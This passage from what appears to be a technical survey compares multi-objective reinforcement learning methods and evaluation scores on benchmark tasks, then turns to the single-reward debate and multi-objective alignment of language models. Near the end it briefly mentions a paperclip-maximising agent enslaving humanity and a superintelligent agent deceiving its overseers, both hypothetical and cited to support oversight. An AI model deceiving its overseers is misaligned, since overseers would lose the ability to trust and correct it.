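If the predictions are exact, the combined policy does at least as well under w as the best stored policy. GPI-LS adds "linear support", a rule for choosing the next weights to train on. The candidates are the weights where stored policies tie, because the possible gain is greatest there. With the nearest and farthest treasures stored, the only tie is at a treasure weight of 18/141. No other treasure scores higher at that weight, so the search ends with two policies.

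*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into a sequence of constrained problems. Its algorithm, IPRO, first finds the best policy for each objective alone, which gives a box that contains the whole front. It then picks a return vector, called the referent, in the box and runs a learner to search for a policy that beats the referent on every objective. If the learner succeeds, IPRO rules out all returns that the new policy dominates and all returns that beat the new policy on every objective. If the learner fails, IPRO rules out all returns that beat the referent.

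On the original treasure map, the box runs from (1, −19) to (124, −1). With (1, −19) as the referent, IPRO's scoring rule selects the treasure worth 50. Any missing point must then lie below one of two corners, (50, −1) or (124, −14). IPRO uses such corners u and the points v found so far to bound the error:

error ≤ max over u of min over v of maxᵢ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

The bound here is 13, the distance from (50, −1) to (50, −14). For every missing point, some found policy would match or beat it if improved by 13 on each objective. Röpke and colleagues state the theorem for ordinary distance, but it can fail in that form. For example, the missing point (24, −13) is 23 units from the nearest found point, (1, −1), which exceeds the bound of 13.

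IPRO's guarantees assume a learner that never misses an existing solution. Finding a deterministic policy with memory that beats a given referent is NP-hard, so in practice IPRO uses deep reinforcement learning and corrects mistakes when it finds them. It also reuses one network that takes the referent as an extra input, which puts it between the two designs.

Two older methods often appear as baselines. The Radial Algorithm trains a separate policy for each of several weightings. MO-NES learns a probability distribution over whole policies, and that distribution took 7,448 parameters for policies of 30 parameters each.

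### LC-MOPG on treasure maps, fruit trees and Minecart

Kanazawa and Gupta report these hypervolumes for LC-MOPG, their latent-code method, and for earlier methods:

| Problem | LC-MOPG | Other single networks | Older multi-policy methods | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, convex | 241.73 | PD-MORL 241.73, envelope 227.89 | – | 241.73 |
| Deep Sea Treasure, original | 22,855 | Pareto Conditioned Networks 22,845 | Radial Algorithm 22,437, MO-NES 17,385 | 22,855 |
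| Fruit tree, depth 6 | 9,302 | PD-MORL 9,299, envelope 8,428 | – | 9,302 |
| Fruit tree, depth 7 | 12,291 | PD-MORL 11,420, envelope 6,395 | – | 12,302 |
| Minecart | 198.2 | Pareto Conditioned Networks 197.6 | Radial Algorithm 123.9, MO-NES 123.8 | below 199.8 |

LC-MOPG scores at least as high as every method it is compared with, but Kanazawa and Gupta ran only LC-MOPG and copied the other scores from earlier papers. They averaged the best test scores LC-MOPG reached during each of five training runs.

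The copied score for envelope Q-learning on the convex map is 6% below the optimum, but Yang and colleagues reported finding all the good policies on that map. The score may come from a run with different settings, so it is weak evidence that envelope learning can't solve the problem.

On the original map, the Radial Algorithm found only the two ends of the front, and its average hypervolume is slightly lower than the 22,444 that the farthest treasure gives by itself. LC-MOPG leads Pareto Conditioned Networks by 10 units, equivalent to one missed treasure in one of five runs.

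The largest gap is on the deepest fruit tree, where LC-MOPG scores 7.6% higher than PD-MORL. Envelope learning scores lower there than on the smaller tree, although the larger tree has a higher optimum. LC-MOPG's result depended on careful tuning and a sample of 1,500 codes. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the method itself without rerunning the other methods with similar tuning and sampling.

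On Minecart, LC-MOPG and Pareto Conditioned Networks are tied, because their scores differ by 0.6, which is less than the spread of 0.7 between runs of Pareto Conditioned Networks. LC-MOPG trained for up to 120 million steps on Minecart, at a maximum of 100 steps per episode. The two rerun Minecart comparisons below allowed 2 million steps.

### Reruns under a common protocol

Kubo and colleagues compared five single networks with C-MORL on eight tasks. Every method had 2 million steps and eight training runs, and the same script computed all the scores. Four of the six methods appear below. CMDPI is their smooth Tchebycheff method with the full penalty for departing from the previous policy, and PCSAC is the simpler variant.

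| Task | Weighted-sum network | PCSAC | CMDPI | C-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, convex | 800 | 10 | 1,010 | 1,990 |
| Deep Sea Treasure, original | 2,010 | 180 | 8,310 | 6,740 |
| Fruit tree | 5,300 | 15,500 | 15,200 | 900 |
| Minecart | 0 | 24 | 65 | 0 |
| Lunar lander (×10¹⁰) | 0.00 | 3.77 | 0.78 | 2.91 |
| Reacher (×10⁶) | 1.36 | 2.08 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Fishwood | 560 | 940 | 1,560 | 50 |
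| Four-room | 7.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 0 |

C-MORL comes first only on the convex treasure map. A single network comes first on the other seven tasks, though on four-room that network is trained with PreCo, a method that adjusts conflicting gradients before each update.

However, the scores on the treasure maps are surprisingly low. The weighted-sum network scored 800 on the convex map in every run, and CAPQL and PreCo had the same score. With a reference point of (0, −100), a network that always went to the second treasure, which is worth 8.2 and takes three steps, would score about that much (8.2 × 97 = 795). With that reference point, the full front would score 2,179 and the farthest treasure alone 1,920, so C-MORL may have scored highest mainly because it reached the deeper treasures.

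LC-MOPG solved this map in at most 600,000 steps, so one network can represent the whole front, and the failures are better explained by poor exploration. On the original map, the same reference point would give the farthest treasure alone a hypervolume of 10,044, which is higher than CMDPI's winning average.

C-MORL's hypervolume of zero on Minecart is also suspicious. Ambadkar and colleagues gave it the same number of steps and got 465, against 535 for D3PO and 505 for GPI-LS. D3PO's lead over GPI-LS is within the spread between runs. Ambadkar and colleagues used a different reference point from Kubo and colleagues, so the raw hypervolumes from the two studies are not comparable. But C-MORL reached 87% of D3PO's score in the first study, so its zero in Kubo and colleagues' study was probably caused by a problem with its settings.

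Röpke and colleagues also compare methods directly, with five runs of each. The table shows the largest distance from any point on the front to the nearest policy found, so lower is better. For Minecart and Reacher, they had to estimate the front by pooling results from all the methods.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C, an actor-critic method | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
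| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.50 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

On the treasure map, Pareto Conditioned Networks tie with IPRO. They need fewer samples because they learn many policies at once, while IPRO learns one at a time. On Minecart, whose designers intended a convex front, envelope learning ties with GPI-LS. On Reacher, both versions of IPRO clearly beat the two single networks. IPRO does worse with Q-learning, with a distance of 15.02 on Reacher, so its advantage depends on the learning algorithm it uses.

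Envelope learning's runs on the treasure map were very uneven, which its average doesn't show. The standard deviation of 46.8 fits four runs with distances of about 5 and one of 122, where the agent found nothing beyond the treasure worth 2.

Röpke and colleagues kept every undominated return that a method produced at any evaluation during training, so the comparison also counts policies that the method later lost. If GPI-LS had found only the two supported treasures, its distance would have been at least 10, so it must have reached others during training. A user who wanted all those policies from a single-network method might have to store several old copies of the network, which would reduce the intended memory savings.

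### Robots and a nine-objective building

The strongest results for a single network come from Ambadkar and colleagues. They gave each method 5 million steps in total and trained it five times per task:

| Task | D3PO | CAPQL | PreCo | C-MORL | PG-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 objectives (×10⁵) | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, 3 objectives (×10⁷) | 2.20 | 1.62 | 1.70 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
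| Ant, 2 objectives (×10⁵) | 2.88 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Ant, 3 objectives (×10⁷) | 3.65 | 1.08 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Humanoid, 2 objectives (×10⁵) | 4.03 | 1.69 | 1.98 | 2.08 | 0.00 |
| Building, 9 objectives (×10³¹) | 7.77 | 4.29 | timed out | 6.38 | timed out |

D3PO, CAPQL and PreCo each use one network. In the building task, the policy controls heating in 23 zones, with separate objectives for energy cost, temperature and sudden changes in power on each of three floors. PreCo and PG-MORL did not finish the building task within five days, and GPI-LS did not finish any of the six tasks.

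Ambadkar and colleagues fixed two problems with earlier comparisons. First, they counted the steps of all parallel processes. The original papers on PG-MORL and C-MORL gave step counts for one process although training used six to eight, so the true number of steps was six to eight times as high. Second, they reran the baselines on the current version of the simulator, since the original papers used an older one. According to Zhao and colleagues, the current version fixes a bug that let robots earn rewards in an unhealthy state.

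The same percentage improvement in returns produces a larger hypervolume lead when there are more objectives. On the building task, which has nine objectives, D3PO's hypervolume is 22% larger than C-MORL's. Increasing every return's distance from the reference point by 2.2% would have the same effect, because the gain multiplies across the objectives. On the two-objective ant task, D3PO's lead over PreCo corresponds to a 57% increase in that distance on each objective, a much larger difference in performance.

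The number of policies differs too. C-MORL keeps at most 200, while Ambadkar and colleagues found more than 2,000 undominated preferences for D3PO on the building task. Scoring D3PO on only 200 sampled preferences would show how much of its small lead on that task comes from the larger set.

Late weighting explains only part of D3PO's lead on the robots. In the ablations, D3PO with early weighting scored 1.53 on the two-objective ant after 1.5 million steps, more than any other method in the table scored after 5 million. On the humanoid, D3PO without its diversity term collapsed to a single point but still scored 2.32, more than C-MORL's whole collection. Much of D3PO's advantage therefore comes from learning to move well, perhaps because of its PPO implementation and settings. The baselines used D3PO's network sizes and PPO settings, which may not suit them.

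Kubo and colleagues also compared single networks with GPI-PD, a version of generalised policy improvement, on robot tasks. All the methods used learned models of the environment, and each had 500,000 real steps. PCSAC beat GPI-PD on all eight tasks, but so did a plain weighted-sum network built on the same code. The smooth Tchebycheff score therefore can't be the main reason PCSAC beat GPI-PD.

The robot results of Hyper-MORL and PD-MORL also favour one network over stored collections, but scores from different papers cannot be used for a wider ranking because the studies differ in rewards, reference points and discounting. For example, Ambadkar and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, while Kubo and colleagues do not discount returns. For an ant robot, the best published scores are 288,000 for D3PO, 7.1 million for Pareto front tracking, 8.6 million for PSL-MORL and 90 million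 for PCSAC with a learned model.

### Training budgets and the choice of learner

A budget of 5 million steps is very small for PG-MORL, which must divide it among a population of policies. Zhao and colleagues ran it for 85 million steps on the two-objective ant and 135 million on the three-objective hopper. D3PO's wins are therefore good evidence for using one network when experience is scarce, but they do not show which design is better after long training.

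Pareto front tracking shows that separate policies can also learn from less experience. Zhao and colleagues tested it with PPO and with TD7, an algorithm that reuses stored transitions. Each entry gives the hypervolume, with the number of steps in millions in brackets:

| Task | Tracking with TD7 | Tracking with PPO | PG-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 objectives (×10⁶) | 7.14 (19) | 0.43 (25) | 0.68 (85) |
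| Half-cheetah, 2 objectives (×10⁶) | 3.51 (5) | 3.10 (14) | 3.04 (42) |
| Hopper, 2 objectives (×10⁷) | 3.68 (19) | 3.37 (27) | 3.16 (85) |
| Swimmer, 2 objectives (×10⁶) | 3.54 (4) | 3.49 (6) | 3.46 (21) |
| Hopper, 3 objectives (×10¹⁰) | 9.61 (39) | 7.58 (56) | 7.63 (135) |

When both methods use PPO as the learner, tracking scores about the same as PG-MORL on most tasks in a quarter to two fifths of the steps, but it does worse on the ant. Replacing PPO with TD7 raises tracking's score on the ant about 17-fold. In Ambadkar and colleagues' ant results, the largest gap between one network and a collection is about 13-fold.

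Each result comes from only three runs, and Zhao and colleagues turned off the interpolation that PG-MORL normally uses to fill gaps in its front. They also did not test a single-network method. A fair test would compare D3PO, or a single network trained with TD7, with tracking, using the same learner and number of steps for both.

### Savings in memory and experience

The clearest advantage of a single network is that it saves memory. For the two-objective ant, D3PO has 23,314 parameters and C-MORL's collection has 3,770,852, about 160 times as many. For the humanoid, the ratio is 24. But the ant collection is only 14 megabytes, so memory is rarely a reason to avoid separate policies of this size. Memory would matter much more if each policy had a billion parameters.

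Savings in experience are less consistent. D3PO covers a robot's front with 5 million steps, but LC-MOPG may need 120 million for Minecart because it uses each run for only one update. Tracking with TD7, which stores separate policies, needs 5 million steps on the half-cheetah. Both a single network and a collection that starts each new policy from its neighbour can share what they learn between trade-offs.

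## What coverage, expected utility and control scores add to hypervolume

On the original Deep Sea Treasure map, with the reference point at (0, −200), a learner that finds only the nearest and farthest treasures reaches 98.3% of the optimal hypervolume. Other scores give very different results for the same learner:

| Score | Two end treasures | All ten treasures | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
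| Hypervolume | 22,462 | 22,855 | higher |
| Coverage ratio F1 | 0.33 | 1 | higher |
| Additive ε-indicator | 10 | 0 | lower |
| Sparsity | 15,453 | 438 | lower |
| Expected utility, linear preferences | 53.65 | 53.65 | higher |

### Coverage ratio F1

The coverage ratio counts solutions. Yang and colleagues build it from two proportions. Precision is the share of the found return vectors that belong to a target set, and recall is the share of the target set that the learner found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

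F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both end treasures lie on the Pareto front, so precision is 1. The learner has two of the ten points, so recall is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33.

The score can depend heavily on the choice of target set. Yang and colleagues use the convex coverage set, which on the original map contains only the two end treasures. The same learner would score a perfect 1 against this set because it has found everything that weighted sums can select, even though that is only a fifth of the front.

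The score also needs a tolerance ε, because learned returns rarely match the target exactly. A found vector x matches a target y if ‖x − y‖₁/‖y‖₁ ≤ ε. With a tolerance of 5%, a run to the farthest treasure can take seven extra steps and still count, while a run to the treasure worth 8 can't take any. The published formula counts every matching vector separately. Unless dominated vectors are removed first, a learner that found only the farthest treasure, by eight routes of different lengths, could have a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89.

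F1 can reveal inconsistencies between published results. On the convex map, Yang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.994 for envelope Q-learning, with a standard deviation of 0.001 over five runs. A run that missed one of the ten treasures would score at most 0.947, so every run must have reached all ten, at least within the tolerance. The low hypervolume that later papers quote for this method must therefore come either from other runs or from wasteful routes that the tolerance allowed.

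### The ε-indicator

F1 treats all missing points alike, even if the learner has found a close substitute for one of them. The additive ε-indicator measures how far away the substitutes are. It is the smallest ε for which every point on the front has some found policy that is at most ε worse on each objective:

I = max over v in the front of min over s in S of maxᵢ (vᵢ − sᵢ)

One of the missing treasures is worth 16. The nearest treasure is worth 15 less, and the farthest takes 10 more steps, so the better substitute falls short by 10. The other seven missing treasures have closer substitutes, so the learner scores 10.

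This number is an upper bound on how much weighted return a user can lose. Preference weights sum to one, so a policy that is at most ε worse on every objective has a weighted return at most ε worse. The bound can be loose. Here it is 10, but users with linear preferences lose nothing.

Only the worst gap affects the score. A learner that also found the treasures worth 2, 3 and 5 would still score 10. The ε-indicator also compares a shortfall in treasure directly with a shortfall in time, so the score depends on their units. If each step took a minute and the researcher counted seconds, the score would rise to 73, and the treasure worth 74 would determine it. Scaling each objective to the range from 0 to 1 gives a score of 0.28, and the treasure worth 50 determines it.

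*Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, Gareev and colleagues, 2023) describes inverted generational distance, which combines the gaps into one score instead. It takes the distance from each point on the known front to the nearest found policy, squares and adds these distances, takes the square root, and divides by the number of points. The score would improve if the learner found the three extra treasures, but it also depends on units. For the learner that found two treasures, the treasures worth 50 and 74 account for 82% of the total squared distance.

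### Sparsity

Sparsity measures the gaps between found policies, so it needs no known front. For N undominated return vectors, let Sⱼ(i) be the i-th value of objective j in sorted order. Then

sparsity = 1/(N − 1) × Σⱼ Σᵢ (Sⱼ(i) − Sⱼ(i + 1))²

The two end treasures differ by 123 units of treasure and 18 steps, so a set containing only those two has a sparsity of 123² + 18² = 15,453. The full front's sparsity is 438, and the lower score correctly indicates that its choices are more closely spaced.

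A learner stuck at the two nearest treasures has a sparsity of 1² + 2² = 5, which is far better than the score of the full front, even though the learner has missed eight treasures. Low sparsity can therefore be a sign of collapse. Sparsity comparisons are useful only between sets that cover about the same range of returns. A set with a single policy has no sparsity, because the formula divides by zero.

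### Expected utility

Expected utility starts from the users. It draws preference weights w at random, lets each user pick the best policy in the set, and averages the results:

EU(S) = E[max over G in S of w · G]

With uniformly distributed weights, the two end treasures score 53.65, the same as the full front. The other eight add nothing because no user with linear preferences would pick them. The farthest treasure alone scores 52.5, or 98% of the optimum, because the large treasure values outweigh time under most weights.

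The difference is large for users with deadlines. Suppose each user wants as much treasure as possible by a deadline that is equally likely to be any number of steps from 1 to 19. The full set of deterministic policies yields 28.2 units on average. The two end treasures alone yield 7.5, or 27% of that, because only users with the latest deadline can reach the farthest one in time. An expected utility figure therefore means little without the distribution of preferences used to compute it.

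Hypervolume, F1 and linear expected utility are all correct for this learner, but they measure different effects of the eight treasures it misses. Those treasures add less than 2% to the dominated volume, so missing them lowers hypervolume only slightly. F1 drops much more because they make up 80% of the front. Linear expected utility doesn't drop at all, because the missing treasures are worth nothing to users with linear preferences.

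Bonin and colleagues use a related score, effective coverage, which estimates how many distinct trade-offs a set offers. If pₖ is the share of preference weights for which policy k is best,

C = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

For the submarine, the nearest treasure is best for 12.8% of the weights and the farthest for the rest, so C is 1.47. Finding the other eight treasures would not change it. In their relabelling experiments, Bonin and colleagues found that C was a poor guide to lost performance, with a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the change in performance. The share of weights for which utility fell by more than 10% correlated much more strongly, at −0.73. On one hopping robot, training with relabelled data kept a varied set of policies but lost more than 10% of the utility at every weight.

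The choice of score can also affect which agents researchers build. Felten and colleagues chose 15 settings of envelope Q-learning by searching for the highest average hypervolume on Minecart, the ore-collecting task. They warn that a single well-placed point can give a large hypervolume, so such a search may favour settings that reach a few extreme policies.

### What the set contains and what the network delivers

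The formula above assumes that each user gets the best policy in the set. A preference-conditioned network makes the choice itself, and it may choose badly. A second version of expected utility therefore uses the return that the network delivers for each preference:

delivered utility = E[w · G(π_w)]

where π_w is the network's policy when its input is w. Three imaginary submarine networks show the difference:

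| Behaviour of the network | Best in the set | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the right treasure for each weight | 53.65 | 53.65 |
| Knows both end treasures but swaps them | 53.65 | −1.15 |
| Always goes to the farthest treasure | 52.5 | 52.5 |

The second network has the same hypervolume as the first, but almost every user gets the wrong treasure. The gap between the two versions is the utility lost when the network matches preferences to behaviours poorly. The third network ignores its input, yet it has no such gap and scores well on both versions, so high delivered utility does not prove that a user can control the network.

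Papers use similar names for both versions of expected utility. Felten et al. and de las Heras Molins et al. use the version that takes the best policy in the set. Bonin et al. define the delivered version, but they also describe their expected utility as a function of the saved front, which fits the best-in-set version better.

Yang and colleagues measure delivered utility directly. On a restaurant-booking dialogue system that trades success against brevity, envelope Q-learning averaged a utility of 2.65, compared with 2.38 for a network with the plain backup. They also report adaptation error, the average shortfall from the best possible weighted return, as a fraction of that return. When the best return is near zero, as it is on the original treasure map at a treasure weight of about 0.133, even a tiny shortfall produces a huge relative error.

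### Bad members of a set

Hypervolume excludes dominated policies, and both the ε-indicator and the first version of expected utility use only the best available policy, so adding any number of dominated policies to a set leaves all three scores unchanged.

The latent-code networks of Kanazawa and Gupta are an extreme case. Their hypervolume on Minecart is close to its upper limit, but only 247 of the 10,000 rollouts with random codes were on the front. In most of the others, the cart did not return home in time.

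If F1 counted every rollout, precision would be 2.5% and F1 could be at most 0.05. If the researcher first removed dominated returns, precision against the method's own front would be 100%. The failures don't matter to a user who selects a tested code from a table, but they are the most likely outcome for someone who supplies an untested code.

In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose reporting the proportion of non-dominated solutions, which is the share of a network's outputs that none of its other outputs dominates. Calculating it doesn't require a known Pareto front, and for the Minecart rollouts it would be 2.5%. But identical returns do not dominate each other, so a network that always does the same thing scores 100%. Jiang and colleagues therefore read the proportion alongside hypervolume and treat a high proportion with a low hypervolume as a possible sign of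 a local optimum.

### Measuring controllability

De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability as the degree to which changes in preference produce the desired changes in behaviour. For objective d,

CO_d = E[f_d(w, G(π_w))]

where f_d is a measure of how well the returns match the weights. They choose Spearman's rank correlation. The researcher runs the network with many weight vectors, ranks the runs by their weight on objective d, ranks them again by their return on it, and computes

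ρ_d = cov(R(w_d), R(G_d)) / (σ(R(w_d)) × σ(R(G_d)))

where R gives the ranks, cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the return always rises with the weight, 0 means no consistent order, and −1 means that it always falls. Ranks do not depend on units, so the score needs neither normalisation nor a reference point.

The experiments use three video games with three objectives each. In Tetris, the agent earns rewards for clearing lines, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In Snake, it should eat food, eat the remains of dead snakes and stay alive. In MOBA, a battle between two teams, it should gain experience, destroy towers and avoid dying.

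De las Heras Molins and colleagues compared MOPPO, the version of PPO that takes preference weights as input, using ordinary single-reward PPO and MOPPO without the weight input as baselines. For each method and game, they trained 30 agents with different random seeds and evaluated the best performers. They ran the agent that takes weights as input with 30 evenly spaced weight vectors.

| Game | PPO hypervolume | MOPPO without weights | MOPPO | Rank correlations for MOPPO |
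|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | avoiding death 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 | food −0.16, remains −0.66, staying alive 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 | lines 0.87, drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 |

Ordinary PPO, which cannot be steered, had both the highest hypervolume and the highest expected utility in two of the three games. The cosine similarity between weights and returns, another common score, was between 0.65 and 0.79 for the agents that ignored the weights. An agent can easily reach such values without any control. For example, with three objectives, an agent whose normalised returns are always equal scores 1 at equal weights and 0.58 when all the weight is on one objective. Sparsity distinguished the steerable agent from the others in every game, but ranked it worst.

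The scores come from selected agents, so they do not measure how much controllability varies between seeds. The selection used game performance and the return under equal weights, so it did not favour agents that were easy to steer.

### Why PPO won on MOBA

The hypervolume score on MOBA is informative about quality because it shows that at least one PPO return reached 90% of the range on all three objectives. De las Heras Molins and colleagues scaled each objective to the range from 0 to 1 and put the reference point 0.1 beyond the worst values, so the highest possible score is 1.1³ = 1.331. If no return had reached 90% on all three objectives, the dominated volume would be missing a cube with sides of 0.1, and the score could not exceed 1.330. PPO's score of 1.3302 is above this limit.

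Playing well evidently improves all three objectives in this game, so there is little conflict for preference weights to resolve. Users would probably do better with PPO than with the steerable agent, whatever their preferences. Controllability is valuable only when the network's available behaviours are also good.

### Objectives that respond backwards

In Snake, the agent ate fewer remains when their weight was higher. A perfect learner with weighted sums could not respond this way in a fixed environment. Suppose the weight on objective d rises and the other weights shrink in proportion, so the ratio of d's weight to the rest rises from r₁ to r₂. Let A be the best policy before the change and B the best one after it. Each is at least as good as the other under its own weights, and adding these two conditions gives

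(r₂ − r₁)(G_d(B) − G_d(A)) ≥ 0

The return on objective d can therefore stay the same or rise, but it cannot fall.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that the reward design may be the cause. Eating remains earns 0.01, eating food earns 0.1 and a collision subtracts 1. More weight on remains means less weight on survival, so a snake may die before it finds many. Each grid holds 256 snakes, and the behaviour of the others may also change, so imperfect training is not the only possible explanation.

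### What rank correlation misses

Rank correlation does not measure the size of a change. If a submarine's average treasure rises steadily from 123.0 to 123.9 as the weight on treasure goes from 0 to 1, the correlation is 1, although the user has almost no control. Rank correlation does not measure quality either, because adding 50 wasted steps to every route would leave all the ranks unchanged.

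A perfect learner can also get a mediocre control score. On the original treasure map, the best policy for a weighted sum switches once as the treasure weight rises, from the nearest treasure to the farthest. With weights from 0 to 1 at intervals of 0.1, two runs end at the nearest treasure and nine at the farthest. The rank correlation is 0.67, and it falls to 0.58 with very finely spaced weights. No weighted-sum learner can do better on this map without wasting steps or missing the best treasure for some weights, so a low correlation may reflect the shape of the front rather than a failure of the network.

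A plot of return against weight resolves most of these ambiguities, because it shows the size of each change and any plateaus. De las Heras Molins and colleagues plotted this and found plateaus for some objectives. They also changed the weights halfway through one Tetris game, from equal weight on drops and lines to rotation alone. After a short delay, caused by the network's memory of earlier steps, the agent began rotating pieces much more often.

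### GraphAllocBench's ordering score

GraphAllocBench simulates a city in which an agent assigns resources such as water, food and labour to competing demands. Its ordering score also uses Spearman's correlation. For each objective, the test raises that objective's weight from 0 to 1 in steps while drawing the other weights at random. It then rescales the correlation to the range from 0 to 1 and averages over objectives and repetitions.

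Because of the rescaling, a score of 0.5, not 0, means no relationship. Averaging can also hide a reversed response. The three Snake correlations average 0.05, which would give an ordering score of 0.52 and hide both the excellent control over survival and the reversed response for remains.

Jiang and colleagues describe the score as a correlation between weights and returns, but their algorithm compares the sequence of returns with the same returns in sorted order. The two calculations agree unless some returns are equal. The submarine that switches treasures once gets a perfect ordering score because its returns are already sorted. Comparing against sorted returns removes the unfair penalty for plateaus, but it gives an unresponsive network too high a score. If the first ten of eleven weights give the same return and the last gives a slightly higher one, the ordering score is 1, while the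 correlation with the weights is 0.5.

On the benchmark's three largest problems, with 100 resources, 100 demands and five objectives, hypervolume and the ordering score ranked three networks in opposite orders. Two were graph neural networks, which process the links between resources and demands, and they differed in how they summarised the graph. These are the averages over five runs on one of the problems:

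| Network | Hypervolume (×10⁶) | Ordering score | Equivalent rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 7.9 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Graph network, fixed summary | 25.2 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Graph network, learned summary | 33.7 | 0.54 | 0.08 |

The last network's hypervolume is more than four times the first one's. With five objectives, a 34% increase in every return would have the same effect. But the last network's returns barely follow the weights, so a user would have to try many weights to find a suitable policy.

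Two methods showed a similar disagreement between scores on a smaller problem. The hypernetwork method PSL-MORL reached 92% of the optimal hypervolume and a PPO network trained with the smooth Tchebycheff score reached 90%, a difference well within the spread between runs. But the PPO network had a higher ordering score (0.92 versus 0.65) and a larger proportion of non-dominated solutions (86% versus 27%), so the additional scores give a clear reason to choose it.

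### Choosing scores for a practical question

The right scores depend on how someone will use the trained network and on whether the front is known.

| Question | Scores to report |
|---|---|
| Has the learner found every compromise on a known front? | F1 against the Pareto front, with the tolerance, after removing dominated returns |
| How bad is the worst gap in a known front? | ε-indicator, with the scale of each objective |
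| Which of two sets is better when the front is unknown? | Hypervolume at several reference points, and best-in-set expected utility for the likely users |
| How fine is the choice between policies? | Sparsity, if the sets cover similar ranges |
| What will users get when they enter their preferences? | Delivered utility, and its gap from the best in the set |
| Does raising a weight have the intended effect? | Rank correlation for each objective, with a plot of return against weight |
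| How risky is an untested input? | Proportion of non-dominated outputs, and the rate of outright failures |

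## Trade-offs between several goals in aligning language models

Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs several rewards. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising a single numerical reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its abilities. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that one number cannot express everything an agent should take into account, and that agents built to maximise one are too likely to be unsafe. The dispute matters for language models because their developers want answers that are both helpful and harmless.

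### Whether a single reward is enough

Silver and colleagues argue that a rich environment makes even a simple goal demanding. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves. An agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might have to learn to use tools, persuade people to help or found a company. Many different rewards would therefore lead to similar abilities. They add that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and attitudes to risk.

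Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. They also make three more general objections. A weighted sum cannot select some compromises, and no single number can represent a strict order of priorities. An agent that sees only the total reward learns nothing about the separate goals, so it cannot adapt quickly when priorities change. It can explain a bad decision only by saying that the decision maximised its reward.

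Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give exact conditions for the first objection. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can represent the goal exactly when five conditions hold:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference is allowed, but having no opinion is not.
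- **Transitivity.** Preferences do not run in circles.
- **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

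Giving one goal absolute priority violates continuity. Suppose the submarine's user cares first about avoiding injuries and only then about treasure. This user prefers bringing back 124 units safely to bringing back 50 safely, and prefers either to any run with an injury. A gamble between 124 units and an injury is worse than a safe 50 if there is any chance of injury, and better if there is none. No such gamble is exactly as good as the safe 50, so no scalar reward represents this user's preferences.

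A user who judges only averages can violate the independence axiom, for instance by liking two treasures equally but preferring a random mixture of them to either one. Goals that people cannot compare violate the completeness axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting that rewards can express all goals means rejecting incomparable goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that even some well-defined tasks have no suitable Markov reward, although efficient algorithms can find one when it exists.

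The objection about weighted sums is weaker, because a scalar reward need not be a weighted sum. If a user needs at least 16 units of treasure within 13 steps, a designer can give a reward of 1 for meeting both limits and 0 otherwise, and include the step count in the agent's observations. Fetching the treasure worth 16 or 24 can then earn the reward, although no weighted sum selects either one. But the designer must know the limits before training, and different limits require a new training run.

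A scalar reward is enough for safety only if people's goals meet the five conditions, designers write the right reward, and either priorities stay fixed or retraining takes few resources. *Reward is enough* does not argue for the last two requirements. Its claim is about abilities, and if many rewards produce a capable agent, most of them could produce one with the wrong goal.

A multi-objective approach requires designers to list the goals that matter, since a vector that omits safety is no better than a single number that omits it. People must also be able to understand and correct the agent's choices. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers, but they consider attempted oversight better than none.

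### From one language model per preference to one for all

Developers commonly align language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If each goal has its own reward model, the language model's average scores over many prompts form a return vector.

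The penalty also makes weighted sums behave better than they do on the treasure map. If r(y) is the vector of scores for answer y and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model chooses answers with probability

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w · r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original model. This changes smoothly with the weights, much as CAPQL's policies do because of its entropy bonus. Suppose the original model is equally likely to refuse a question, which scores 1 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness, or to answer it fully, which scores the reverse. With β = 0.2, the trained model gives the full answer 5% of the time at a harmlessness weight of 0.8, 27% at 0.6 and 50% at 0.5. Without the penalty, it would switch abruptly at 0.5. But the compromise at equal weights is a coin toss between two extremes, which may suit nobody. A better compromise requires a careful answer that scores well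 on both goals.
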